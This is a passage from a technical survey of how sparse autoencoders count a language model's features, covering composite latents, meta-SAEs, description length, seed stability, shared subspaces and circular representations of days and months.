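Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by their evidence, and they require an explanation of the network's computation to include an intervention that changes its behaviour. Shen and colleagues intervened on features for the first letter of a word. Removing the main latent for a letter had an average effect of 3.91 on the model's raw output scores with the graph SAE and 3.23 with a standard SAE. The graph SAE's advantage per latent was 21% with one latent for each letter, 5% with two and under 3% with more. This suggests that the graph SAE collected more of the letter's direction in one latent. These results don't test the graph's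 links, because the researchers chose the latents using letter probes rather than their place in the graph.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, asked which general latents remain useful when training starts again. They began with the SAEBench Matryoshka dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and estimated how much each latent in the shortest prefix affected the model's next-token loss. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total, froze the encoder directions of these latents and retrained everything else. After seven such cycles, 197 of about 65,000 latents had been selected in both of the last two. When they froze random directions instead, the SAE almost stopped using them during training, so the selected directions were useful for more than their position at the front of the list. The count of 197 depends on the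 90% threshold and on how many latents may be active, and copying the chosen directions from one cycle to the next helps them survive, so it should not be read as an estimate of how many general features Gemma has.

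## Composite latents, their parts and the shortest description

If a network has a definite number of features, some list of them should be correct whatever the SAE's width or design. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the entries on such a list *canonical units*. The list must be unique, so no other list would do as well, and complete, so it leaves out nothing the network represents. Its entries must be atomic, meaning none breaks down into smaller units.

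Researchers first hoped that single neurons would meet these conditions, and later that a wide enough SAE would find units that do. Leask and colleagues doubted this. They tested SAEs for completeness by moving latents between dictionaries and for atomicity by breaking latents into parts.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

A researcher can add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. Leask and colleagues call this *stitching*. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that content, and the combined output now includes it twice.

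They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they classified latents by decoder direction. A latent in the larger dictionary counts as *novel* if its direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Otherwise it counts as a restatement of a latent in the smaller dictionary.

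The second-smallest dictionary had 1,536 latents, of which 657 were novel compared with the 768 in the smallest. One of them fired on "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary fired on words such as "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.35. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap in error between the two dictionaries. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Leask and colleagues found more novel latents each time they doubled the dictionary size, up to 12,288 latents.

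Adding up dictionary sizes overstates the number of features because it counts restatements as new features. The two smallest dictionaries have 2,304 latents in total, but only 1,425 remain after removing the restatements. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask built an SAE with these 1,425 latents and retrained its decoder. The merged dictionary was smaller than the two originals combined, but it used more active latents to describe each input, an average of 53 compared with 35 and 40 for the originals.

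The figure of 1,425 also depends on the cosine threshold, which Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary. They added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller dictionary separately and recorded the change in error.

| Class by cosine | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (0.7 or less) | 628 | 29 |
| Restatement (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

The threshold predicts the direction of the change for about 80% of the latents. But nearly a third of the restatements lowered the error. If we keep every latent that lowered the error when added alone, the merged list has 1,677 entries instead of 1,425.

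### What the threshold separates

Suppose the smaller dictionary has a latent for a parent feature, with direction p, and the larger one has a latent for a child whose activation is p + ra. Both p and a have length one and are perpendicular, so r is the length of the child's offset relative to its parent. The cosine between the two latents is

1/√(1 + r²)

which exceeds 0.7 only if r is below about 1.02. A child counts as a restatement if what it shares with its parent is about as large as what sets it apart, or larger.

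This threshold has some justification. On the child's inputs, the smaller dictionary returns p, with a squared error of r². Adding the child's latent changes the output to 2p + ra, with a squared error of 1. The addition therefore reduces the error only if r is greater than 1. At r = 1, the cosine is just over 0.7.

But "novel" then includes many latents that only refine an existing one. In the toy network from earlier, "spaniel" has a cosine of 0.58 with "animal" and 0.82 with "dog". The spaniel latent is novel if the smaller dictionary has only "animal", and a restatement if it also has "dog". The number of novel latents measures how much one dictionary adds to another, not how many unrelated features it contains.

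A combination of existing features can also fall below the threshold. If a latent is the sum of k perpendicular directions of equal length, its cosine with each of them is 1/√k, which is 0.58 when k is 3. So a latent for "large blue square" would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary had all three parts. But adding it would raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 novel latents did that, so such cases were probably rare in this comparison.

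In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, the effect on the error changed sign at a cosine of about 0.4, so Leask and colleagues used that threshold instead. At 0.4, a child counts as a restatement unless its offset is at least 2.29 times as long as its parent. The threshold may differ because the smaller Gemma dictionary represents such inputs with several latents, each only moderately similar to the new one.

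Some restatements in GPT-2 were similar to more than one latent in the smaller dictionary, which ordinary splitting wouldn't produce. This suggested that the larger dictionary had joined separate latents into *composite latents*, each representing a combination of features.

### Breaking latents into parts

To look for composite latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, the *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 *meta-latents*, with about four active per direction, and explained 55.47% of the variance of the directions. The researchers set the average of four, so it isn't evidence that a typical latent has four parts.

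The parts often made sense. Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier report on the same work, list six for a latent that responds to Albert Einstein:

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
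| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The squares of these strengths add up to 0.37, so if the six directions are roughly perpendicular, they account for a little over a third of the squared length of the Einstein direction. The rest could be unique to Einstein, or it could break down further. Other meta-latents were harder to interpret, and the one active most often had no clear meaning.

In a broader test, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the description of the whole latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing, so the parts clearly carry information about the whole. But the wrong options came from random latents, which made the test easier. If the parts include "German" and "science", Einstein is easy to pick out from four unrelated subjects, but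 would be harder to pick out if the options included Edison or Newton.

Meta-SAEs can also describe how latents split. In one example, a latent for the word "talk" split into seven at the next width. The original had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking, and the seven more specific latents combined it with others, such as one for verbs used as nouns. Bart and colleagues point out that they trained this meta-SAE on dictionaries of eight widths at once. Broad latents recur across widths, so they appeared more often in the training data, which favored giving them their own meta-latents.

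Many meta-latents closely resemble latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from small SAEs and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. A latent in a wide dictionary is therefore roughly a sum of latents from a narrower one, which contradicts the idea that wider dictionaries get closer to atomic units.

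The narrower dictionary doesn't necessarily contain the atoms. Bart and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they note that a meta-SAE as wide as the original dictionary would return the original latents. Researchers again choose the number of parts in the list when they set the meta-SAE's width.

Shi and colleagues also object that the meta-SAE rebuilds decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. Like "dog" and "cat", "Einstein" and "Newton" could share a direction merely because the two names appear in similar sentences, and the meta-SAE would still find a part for scientists.

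The earlier report did include one informal intervention. GPT-2 small associates Tokyo with Japan, Japanese, Asia and the yen. Replacing the latent for Tokyo with the one for Paris changed these to France, French, Europe and the euro. Bart and colleagues then tried to change only some of them by editing the meta-latents. They removed Tokyo's meta-latents for cities, names starting with T and Japan, and added one from Paris for features of Romance languages. The model then associated Tokyo with French and the euro but still placed it in Japan and Asia.

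This shows that the parts can have separate effects, but those effects didn't always match the parts' labels. For example, adding a meta-latent for the letters "us" moved Tokyo to France. The researchers had also searched every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and they couldn't change some attributes separately. In the successful edit, the preference for Japan over France was small. The experiment is too limited to show that the model itself composes cities from these parts.

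### Six properties or nine combinations

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why an SAE would learn composites. In their example, every input is a circle, a square or a triangle, in red, green or blue. The network gives each of these six properties a direction of length one, perpendicular to the other five, and represents an input by adding its colour's direction to its shape's. An SAE can describe the inputs with six atomic latents, one per property, or with nine composite latents, one per combination, such as "blue square". Either set can reconstruct every activation exactly.

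With six latents, two are active on each input, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. With nine, only one is active, at strength 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the nine composites, even though colour and shape are independent and the nine latents carry no more information than the six.

The directions of the six atoms aren't unique either, although their number is clear in these data. We can add any vector to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing any activation, because every input has exactly one colour and one shape. Inputs with a colour but no shape would remove this freedom.

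All of this assumes that the network simply adds the two directions. Addition doesn't record which properties belong together. A picture of a blue square and a red circle would have the same sum as a picture of a red square and a blue circle, so a network that has to tell them apart needs a way to bind each colour to its shape.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys possible ways for a network to combine the representations of two features. In one, the network multiplies them instead of adding them, which gives every pair its own vector and turns m features into as many as m² combined ones. The network itself would then have a feature for "blue square", as the SAE does, and its vector would not be the sum of the vectors for "blue" and "square".

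Another mechanism applies a fixed linear transformation to one of the two items before adding it to the other. "Blue" then has two directions, one for each position in the pair, and an SAE would list both even though they represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas present these arguments as conjectural and report mixed evidence that real networks bind by multiplication. The arguments are still a reason to check whether the parts add up to the whole before dismissing composites as a product of the sparsity penalty.

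### Counting bits instead of active latents

The sparsity penalty does not account for the information needed to specify which latents are active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose comparing dictionaries by *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else. The sender transmits the latent values for each input, and transmits the decoder that turns them back into activations only once. The minimum description length principle selects the dictionary with the shortest total message among those whose reconstruction error stays within a chosen limit.

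The best possible code uses log₂(1/q) bits for an outcome with probability q. If all nine coloured shapes are equally likely, naming one takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Naming a colour and then a shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 bits, which is the same. But a decoder with six directions is shorter than one with nine, so using six atoms gives a shorter total description.

Correlation can reverse this result. Suppose each colour has a different usual shape, and appears with that shape 80% of the time and with each of the other two 10% of the time. All colours and all shapes are still equally common, so naming the two separately takes 3.17 bits, as before. Naming the combination takes only 2.51 bits on average, because common combinations can have shorter codes. The composites therefore save an average of 0.66 bits per input, and with enough data the total saving exceeds the bits needed to describe the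 three extra directions.

The six atoms can match this saving if the code for the shape depends on the colour. The sender names the colour first and then uses a short code for that colour's usual shape, so the total is again 2.51 bits. Correlation therefore favours composites only when the code treats colour and shape as independent.

Ayonrinde and colleagues have a reason for treating latents separately. They argue that people can understand a dictionary only if they can interpret each latent without considering all the others, so they add up the costs of the individual latents. If a latent is only ever on or off, and is on with probability p, its average cost is

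H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

Applying this formula to the coloured shapes changes the winner again, as the last two rows show.

| Dictionary and code | Bits if independent | Bits with usual shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine composites, name the combination | 3.17 | 2.51 |
| Six atoms, name colour and shape separately | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Six atoms, code for the shape depends on the colour | 3.17 | 2.51 |
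| Nine composites, each latent coded separately | 4.53 | 3.78 |
| Six atoms, each latent coded separately | 5.51 | 5.51 |

Coding each latent separately wastes bits on cases that never occur, such as a shape that is both red and blue. It wastes more bits with the six colour and shape latents than with the nine composites, so the composites give the shorter description even when colour and shape are independent. Description length is therefore a clear criterion only after someone has chosen the code.

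When properties can occur together, the separate code does limit composites. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two latents, for properties A and B, with three exclusive ones, for A alone, B alone and both. The three always have fewer active latents on average. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. The two latents need 0.938 bits per input to encode. If the properties are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs and the three latents need 0.954 bits, so adding the composite makes the description longer. If they occur together on 5%, the three need 0.859 bits, so the composite makes it shorter. The two descriptions are equally long when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

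This is a better rule than the one the sparsity penalty gives, because it adds an entry for the pair only when there is evidence that A and B are connected. But the connection is a fact about the data, and doesn't establish whether the network has a unit for the pair.

### Description length in practice

Real latents also vary in strength. Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper limit for this case:

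description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here D is the width of the dictionary and B is the number of bits used to encode one latent's strength. Identifying each active latent takes log₂ D bits. A wider dictionary usually lowers L0 but raises log₂ D, so the shortest description lies between a narrow dictionary and an extremely wide one.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activation values directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The paper also considers the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and only one active at a time. It gives 13,993 bits for this case, but it gets that figure by multiplying B by log₂ D. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, though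 by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE, which reconstructs only 93% of the variance while the alternatives lose nothing. On the other hand, the figures leave out the bits needed to describe the decoder, which would be enormous for a dictionary of all possible sequences.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsity levels to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. In narrow SAEs with many active latents, the dictionary entries were small fragments of digits, while in wide SAEs with few active latents, they looked like whole digits copied from the data. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its entries were longer strokes that could belong to several digits.

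Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, and the result shows how description length can stop a dictionary from memorising its data. But the researchers chose the permitted error, and a stricter limit might have selected a different dictionary. They also trained these SAEs on images rather than a network's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the shortest description matches what a network represents.

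General and specific features have a similar problem. A standard SAE might have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead propose a tree that first encodes whether the input contains an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. They show that the tree always takes fewer bits than coding the two exclusive latents separately. If 20% of inputs contain an animal and 5% contain a bird, the tree takes 0.884 bits per input, compared with 0.896 for the exclusive latents.

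The saving is about 1%, and it disappears with a better code. "Bird", "other animal" and "no animal" are three exclusive outcomes, and naming one of them with the best code also takes 0.884 bits. A shorter description can therefore justify choosing a tree over a wasteful code for the same categories, but it is no evidence that the network has a general feature for "animal".

### The effective number of features

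A different approach gives rare or weak latents less weight in the count. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives each latent a share pᵢ. The *effective number of features* is

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − p₃ ln p₃ − …)

If n latents have equal shares, F is n. If three latents have shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter, F is 2.83. Thousands of latents that almost never fire add very little to F.

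Splitting a latent still raises F. If a latent with share p splits into two latents with share p/2 each, the sum in the exponent rises by p ln 2, which multiplies F by 2ᵖ. For a latent with 1% of the total activation, F rises by 0.7%. If every latent splits this way, F doubles, even though nothing in the network has changed.

Composites can raise or lower F. For the coloured shapes, the six atoms give an F of 6, and the nine composites give 9 if all combinations are equally common. If each colour appears with its usual shape 80% of the time, the composites give 5.7, because three of them account for most of the activation. F measures how evenly an SAE spreads its activation over its latents, so it depends on which latents the SAE has learned.

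Bereska and colleagues tested whether F keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger, as the measured length of a coastline grows with a finer ruler. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons to decide whether certain groups of bits contained an odd number of ones, and trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on its activations. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising at every width they tried, which they attribute to splitting. A weight of 10 suppressed the latents altogether.

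The plateau is encouraging because it shows that a wider dictionary doesn't have to produce a higher count. But the plateau depends on choosing a suitable penalty, and the task was very small. Bereska and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the SAE's configuration shifts all the measurements.

Their tests on small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence provide better evidence that F can reflect something about the network. Some of the transformers were trained in the usual way and others were compiled directly from a program. F was about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting in both kinds of network, although the compiled network for reversing used 45 dimensions. When they compressed the networks into fewer dimensions than F, performance got worse and eventually collapsed. This check uses the network's behaviour as well as the SAE. But these networks showed almost no superposition,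 so the result may not carry over to language models.

In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active, but the effective number was much lower, given as 5,600 in the paper's text and 10,000 in a figure caption. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks measured in the same way. In one of their comparisons, dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced F by up to half.

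They also suggest correcting for splitting by treating latents that always occur together as parts of one feature. This would catch some duplicates, but split latents often occur separately. The position latents that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 fired on groups of sentences that barely overlapped, and only one of the nine coloured shapes is ever active at a time. The proposed rule would not shorten either list.

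## Single directions or whole subspaces as the unit of counting

The counts discussed so far treat each direction as a separate candidate feature. This would be hard to defend if a second SAE trained on the same activations found different directions, or if several directions were inseparable parts of one larger representation. In either case, a *subspace*, such as a plane within the activation space, might be a better unit.

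### Repeating the training

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. Canonical units have to be unique, so a list of them shouldn't depend on the seed. Leask and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-2 SAEs of the same width and found that 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7, which suggests that the seed has little effect on which latents an SAE learns.

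Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward block of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

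Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule for matching latents than Leask and colleagues did, but this probably explains little of the gap. Encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated, and using each latent's nearest neighbour instead of a one-to-one pairing barely changed the result. They point instead to the type and width of the SAE. The earlier GPT-2 results came from narrower SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose used TopK SAEs. In their tests, agreement fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training.

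Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own, and unstable if at most 5% did. JumpReLU, in the last row, gives each latent its own learned threshold for firing.

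| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The type of SAE strongly affects how reproducible the features are, even when the network, width and matching rule are held fixed. The most reproducible type also reconstructs the activations least accurately, so its stability alone is not a reason to prefer its count. The ranking may not hold everywhere, because other researchers have found TopK SAEs more consistent in some settings.

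Combining the latents from several training runs inflates the count when the runs share few latents. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. At that rate, the nine dictionaries would contain about 103,000 latents found only once, over three times the width of a single dictionary. Many of these latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with the latent paired with it in another run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

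High agreement would not settle the question either, since the sparsity penalty may favour the same composites, such as "blue square", in every run.

### Agreement from a shared starting point

Runs can also agree because they share an initialization. Fel and colleagues proposed *archetypal* SAEs, which require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of fixed points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations, and reported that these SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that the archetypal SAEs in that comparison all started with the same decoder directions, while the ordinary ones started with random directions. Because the archetypal dictionaries were identical before training, their similarity afterwards didn't show that training had made them similar.

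Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from *stabilisation*, in which runs that start apart converge. They measured the distance between two dictionaries as one minus the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest counterpart, averaged over latents. On Pythia 160M, archetypal SAEs with random starts began about 0.88 apart and were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs ended about 0.17 apart. When both kinds started from the cluster centres, ordinary SAEs again agreed better than archetypal ones. The tests covered only one layer of one language model and one class of images, and did not include a search over training settings. They still show that the starting point can account for the published advantage of archetypal SAEs.

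The cosine can exaggerate agreement. If activations lie far from zero, vectors near their mean all point in roughly the same direction. In the Pythia experiment, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, but it fell to almost zero once the researchers subtracted the mean.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 to match latents between SAEs. For SAEs with different seeds, the share of latents with a match rose during training to about 20% after roughly 200 million activations. For two SAEs with the same starting weights but a different order of data, the share fell to 30%, so the shared start still made a difference at the end of training. Match rates therefore aren't directly comparable between experiments with different amounts of training or different sources of randomness.

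### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent from one SAE training run can fail to reappear in another even when the network's representation is definite. Suppose a network uses every part of a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can describe any point in the plane exactly, with at most two latents active. But the closest directions across the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. Pooling the two runs would give six latents, although both found the same plane.

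Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. About a tenth of the latents were unstable. Individually, these rarely reappeared in other runs, but they occupied a similar region each time. The directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable latents summarised another's almost as well as the other SAE's own directions did. A classifier trained on one run to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions worked nearly as well on another.

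This region is fairly large. The effective rank of the unstable latents, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, was about 0.6 of the full dimension, compared with 0.8 for stable latents. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so this is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions against about 620. Part of the difference could come from set size, because each SAE had about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,600 stable ones, and a smaller set has a lower effective rank even when the vectors are random.

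Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether a shared subspace could cause instability. They created 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. This supports the proposed mechanism, though the plane alone can't explain such a low rate. If each SAE had 20 random latents exactly in the plane, nearly every latent would have a counterpart within 45 degrees. The SAEs probably used fewer latents for the plane or mixed in directions from outside it. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

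Removing stable latents also affected reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Unstable latents more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. More training reduced their number only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, so stability reflects something the network learned.

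These results suggest counting different parts of a dictionary in different units. A latent that reappears in nearly every run can reasonably be counted on its own, at least as a reproducible part of the SAE's description. For the remaining latents, the dimension of the subspace they share is more meaningful than their number.

### When a plane doesn't divide into two features

A plane can also be the right unit because nothing smaller makes sense. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to have several dimensions, and call it *irreducible* if no choice of axes divides it into simpler features. They describe two ways in which a feature f can be reducible. After a suitable rotation and shift, its coordinates fall into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

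- The feature is *separable* if a and b are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The feature is a *mixture* if it combines two groups of cases that never overlap, and one group needs fewer dimensions. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had its own axis and every dog had one breed.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b under any rotation, where mutual information is the number of bits that one part reveals about the other:

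S(f) = min I(a; b)

A low value means that the feature is nearly separable. Their mixture index looks for a thin band that contains as many of the feature's values as possible:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The maximum is over the band's direction v and offset c. The parameter ε, set to 0.1, controls the band's width. A high maximum suggests a mixture.

For twelve equally likely months, evenly spaced on a circle, S is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Knowing the horizontal position always narrows down the vertical one. M is 0.25, because the best band contains three neighbouring months. If a plane instead held two mutually exclusive features on perpendicular axes, each present half the time, a band along one axis would contain at least half the points. The circle is therefore less reducible than this plane on both measures.

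Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time and testing the result. In GPT-2, they found that the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Out of about 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a score that combines the two indices. The months ranked 105th when the indices were combined differently, so the tests narrow the search but don't identify the circles unambiguously.

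The circles appear as groups of latents because two latents are a poor way to describe a plane under a sparsity penalty, since both would have to be active on most inputs. With more latents, each can cover a short arc, and only one needs to be active at a time. If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, twelve latents used this way leave an average squared error of 0.023, and 24 leave 0.006. A wider dictionary can always divide the circle more finely, so the number of latents depends on the SAE's width and the accuracy required. On a continuous circle, the whole set could also be rotated without increasing the error. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bhalla and colleagues, who studied SAEs on curved representations in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). A concept with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of latents,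 so the latents can be expected to differ between seeds.

### Changing the day on the circle

The two indices describe only how the activations are distributed. To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right despite having both circles, which shows that a circle in the activations doesn't guarantee that the model can do the calculation.

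They then trained a probe to find the plane in which the days or months form a circle. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. They measured how far this shifted the model's output from the original answer toward the answer for the new day. In early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day.

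Editing the plane found through SAE latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it changed the difference in scores between the two answers to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the prompts (lower values mean a stronger effect). The SAE plane transferred better to other layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, while the fitted plane from layer 8 had no useful effect. In tests of positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

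These results are good evidence that the plane represents the day of the week and that Mistral uses it for this task, but they are less evidence that the plane is a single feature. If each day had its own direction in the plane, moving from Monday's position to Thursday's would turn one direction off and another on, with the same effect on the answer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical, not based on interventions.

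### Twelve correlated features on a circle

Circles can also come from separate features that occur together in a regular pattern. According to Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Prieto and colleagues showed that correlations in the training data can produce cyclic arrangements. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the paper by Prieto and colleagues, includes artificial data with twelve "months", each either present or absent. A hidden position z on a curve makes some months more likely than others, through the log-odds

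ℓₖ = 5 wₖ·z − 2

where wₖ is the direction assigned to month k. Suppose these directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one and z points straight at January. Ignoring the small amount of noise in the data, January is then present with probability 0.95, February and December with 0.91, and March and November with 0.62. July's probability is only 0.001. On average, about four months are present at once.

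An autoencoder has to compress these twelve values into fewer dimensions. A linear autoencoder with two hidden dimensions does best by keeping the two patterns that vary most across the data, which retain about 65% of the variance. Since the correlations depend only on how far apart two months are, these patterns are a cosine and a sine around the year. The twelve feature directions therefore form a circle in calendar order, although the experimenter defined each feature separately.

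The circle depends on the correlations between months. If every input had exactly one month, and all twelve were equally common, every pair of months would be related in the same way, and no two dimensions would be better than any others. Linear and ReLU autoencoders produced similar geometry with two- and three-dimensional bottlenecks, but with more dimensions the ReLU version changed to a pattern in which fewer features interfere with one another. A circle may therefore reflect the limited space available to the months as well as the correlations between them.

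This account explains the shape at least as well as a single cyclic feature does, and the tests for irreducibility can't distinguish the two. The tests are applied to the points after compression, when twelve separate features may already lie in one plane. The same problem arises with the toy pentagon of Elhage and colleagues. Its five features occur independently, but the tests would probably rate the plane as fairly irreducible because no line through its centre contains more than one of the five arms.

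### A ring or seven separate points

If the days form one continuous variable, positions between Monday and Tuesday should be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues tested this interpretation in Llama 3.1 8B and reached a different conclusion. Clock times shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference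 between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but hardly at all by position on the circle.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered. For each text, the researchers subtracted the average over seven versions that differed only in the day, which removed most of the scatter and left seven separate clusters.

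They also moved the activation around the circle at an early layer and measured how much the later layers changed. The later activations changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as if the model had seven states with boundaries between them. The change was smoother when they did the same at a layer close to the output, which may explain why earlier experiments had suggested a continuous variable.

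Together, these experiments make seven discrete states more likely than a continuous ring. The sensitivity evidence is the weakest part, because regions of low sensitivity may not always mark real states and the words for the days contribute to the pattern. Days are also discrete themselves, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test months or quantities that vary continuously, such as colour. They also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), where a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't calculate with it, so whether the plane is used at all may depend on the model and task.

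### Counting the months

A dictionary might have twelve latents for the months, all within a plane that represents the time of year. The same representation can then be counted as twelve latents, two dimensions or one plane, depending on the unit of counting.

| Count | Claim about the network | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve features | The network can represent and use each month separately | Changing one month leaves the others intact, even when several are present |
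| Two dimensions | The months share a plane whose individual axes have no special meaning | Training again returns the same plane with different latents |
| One cyclic variable | The network represents a position in the year | Positions between months have intermediate meanings and effects |

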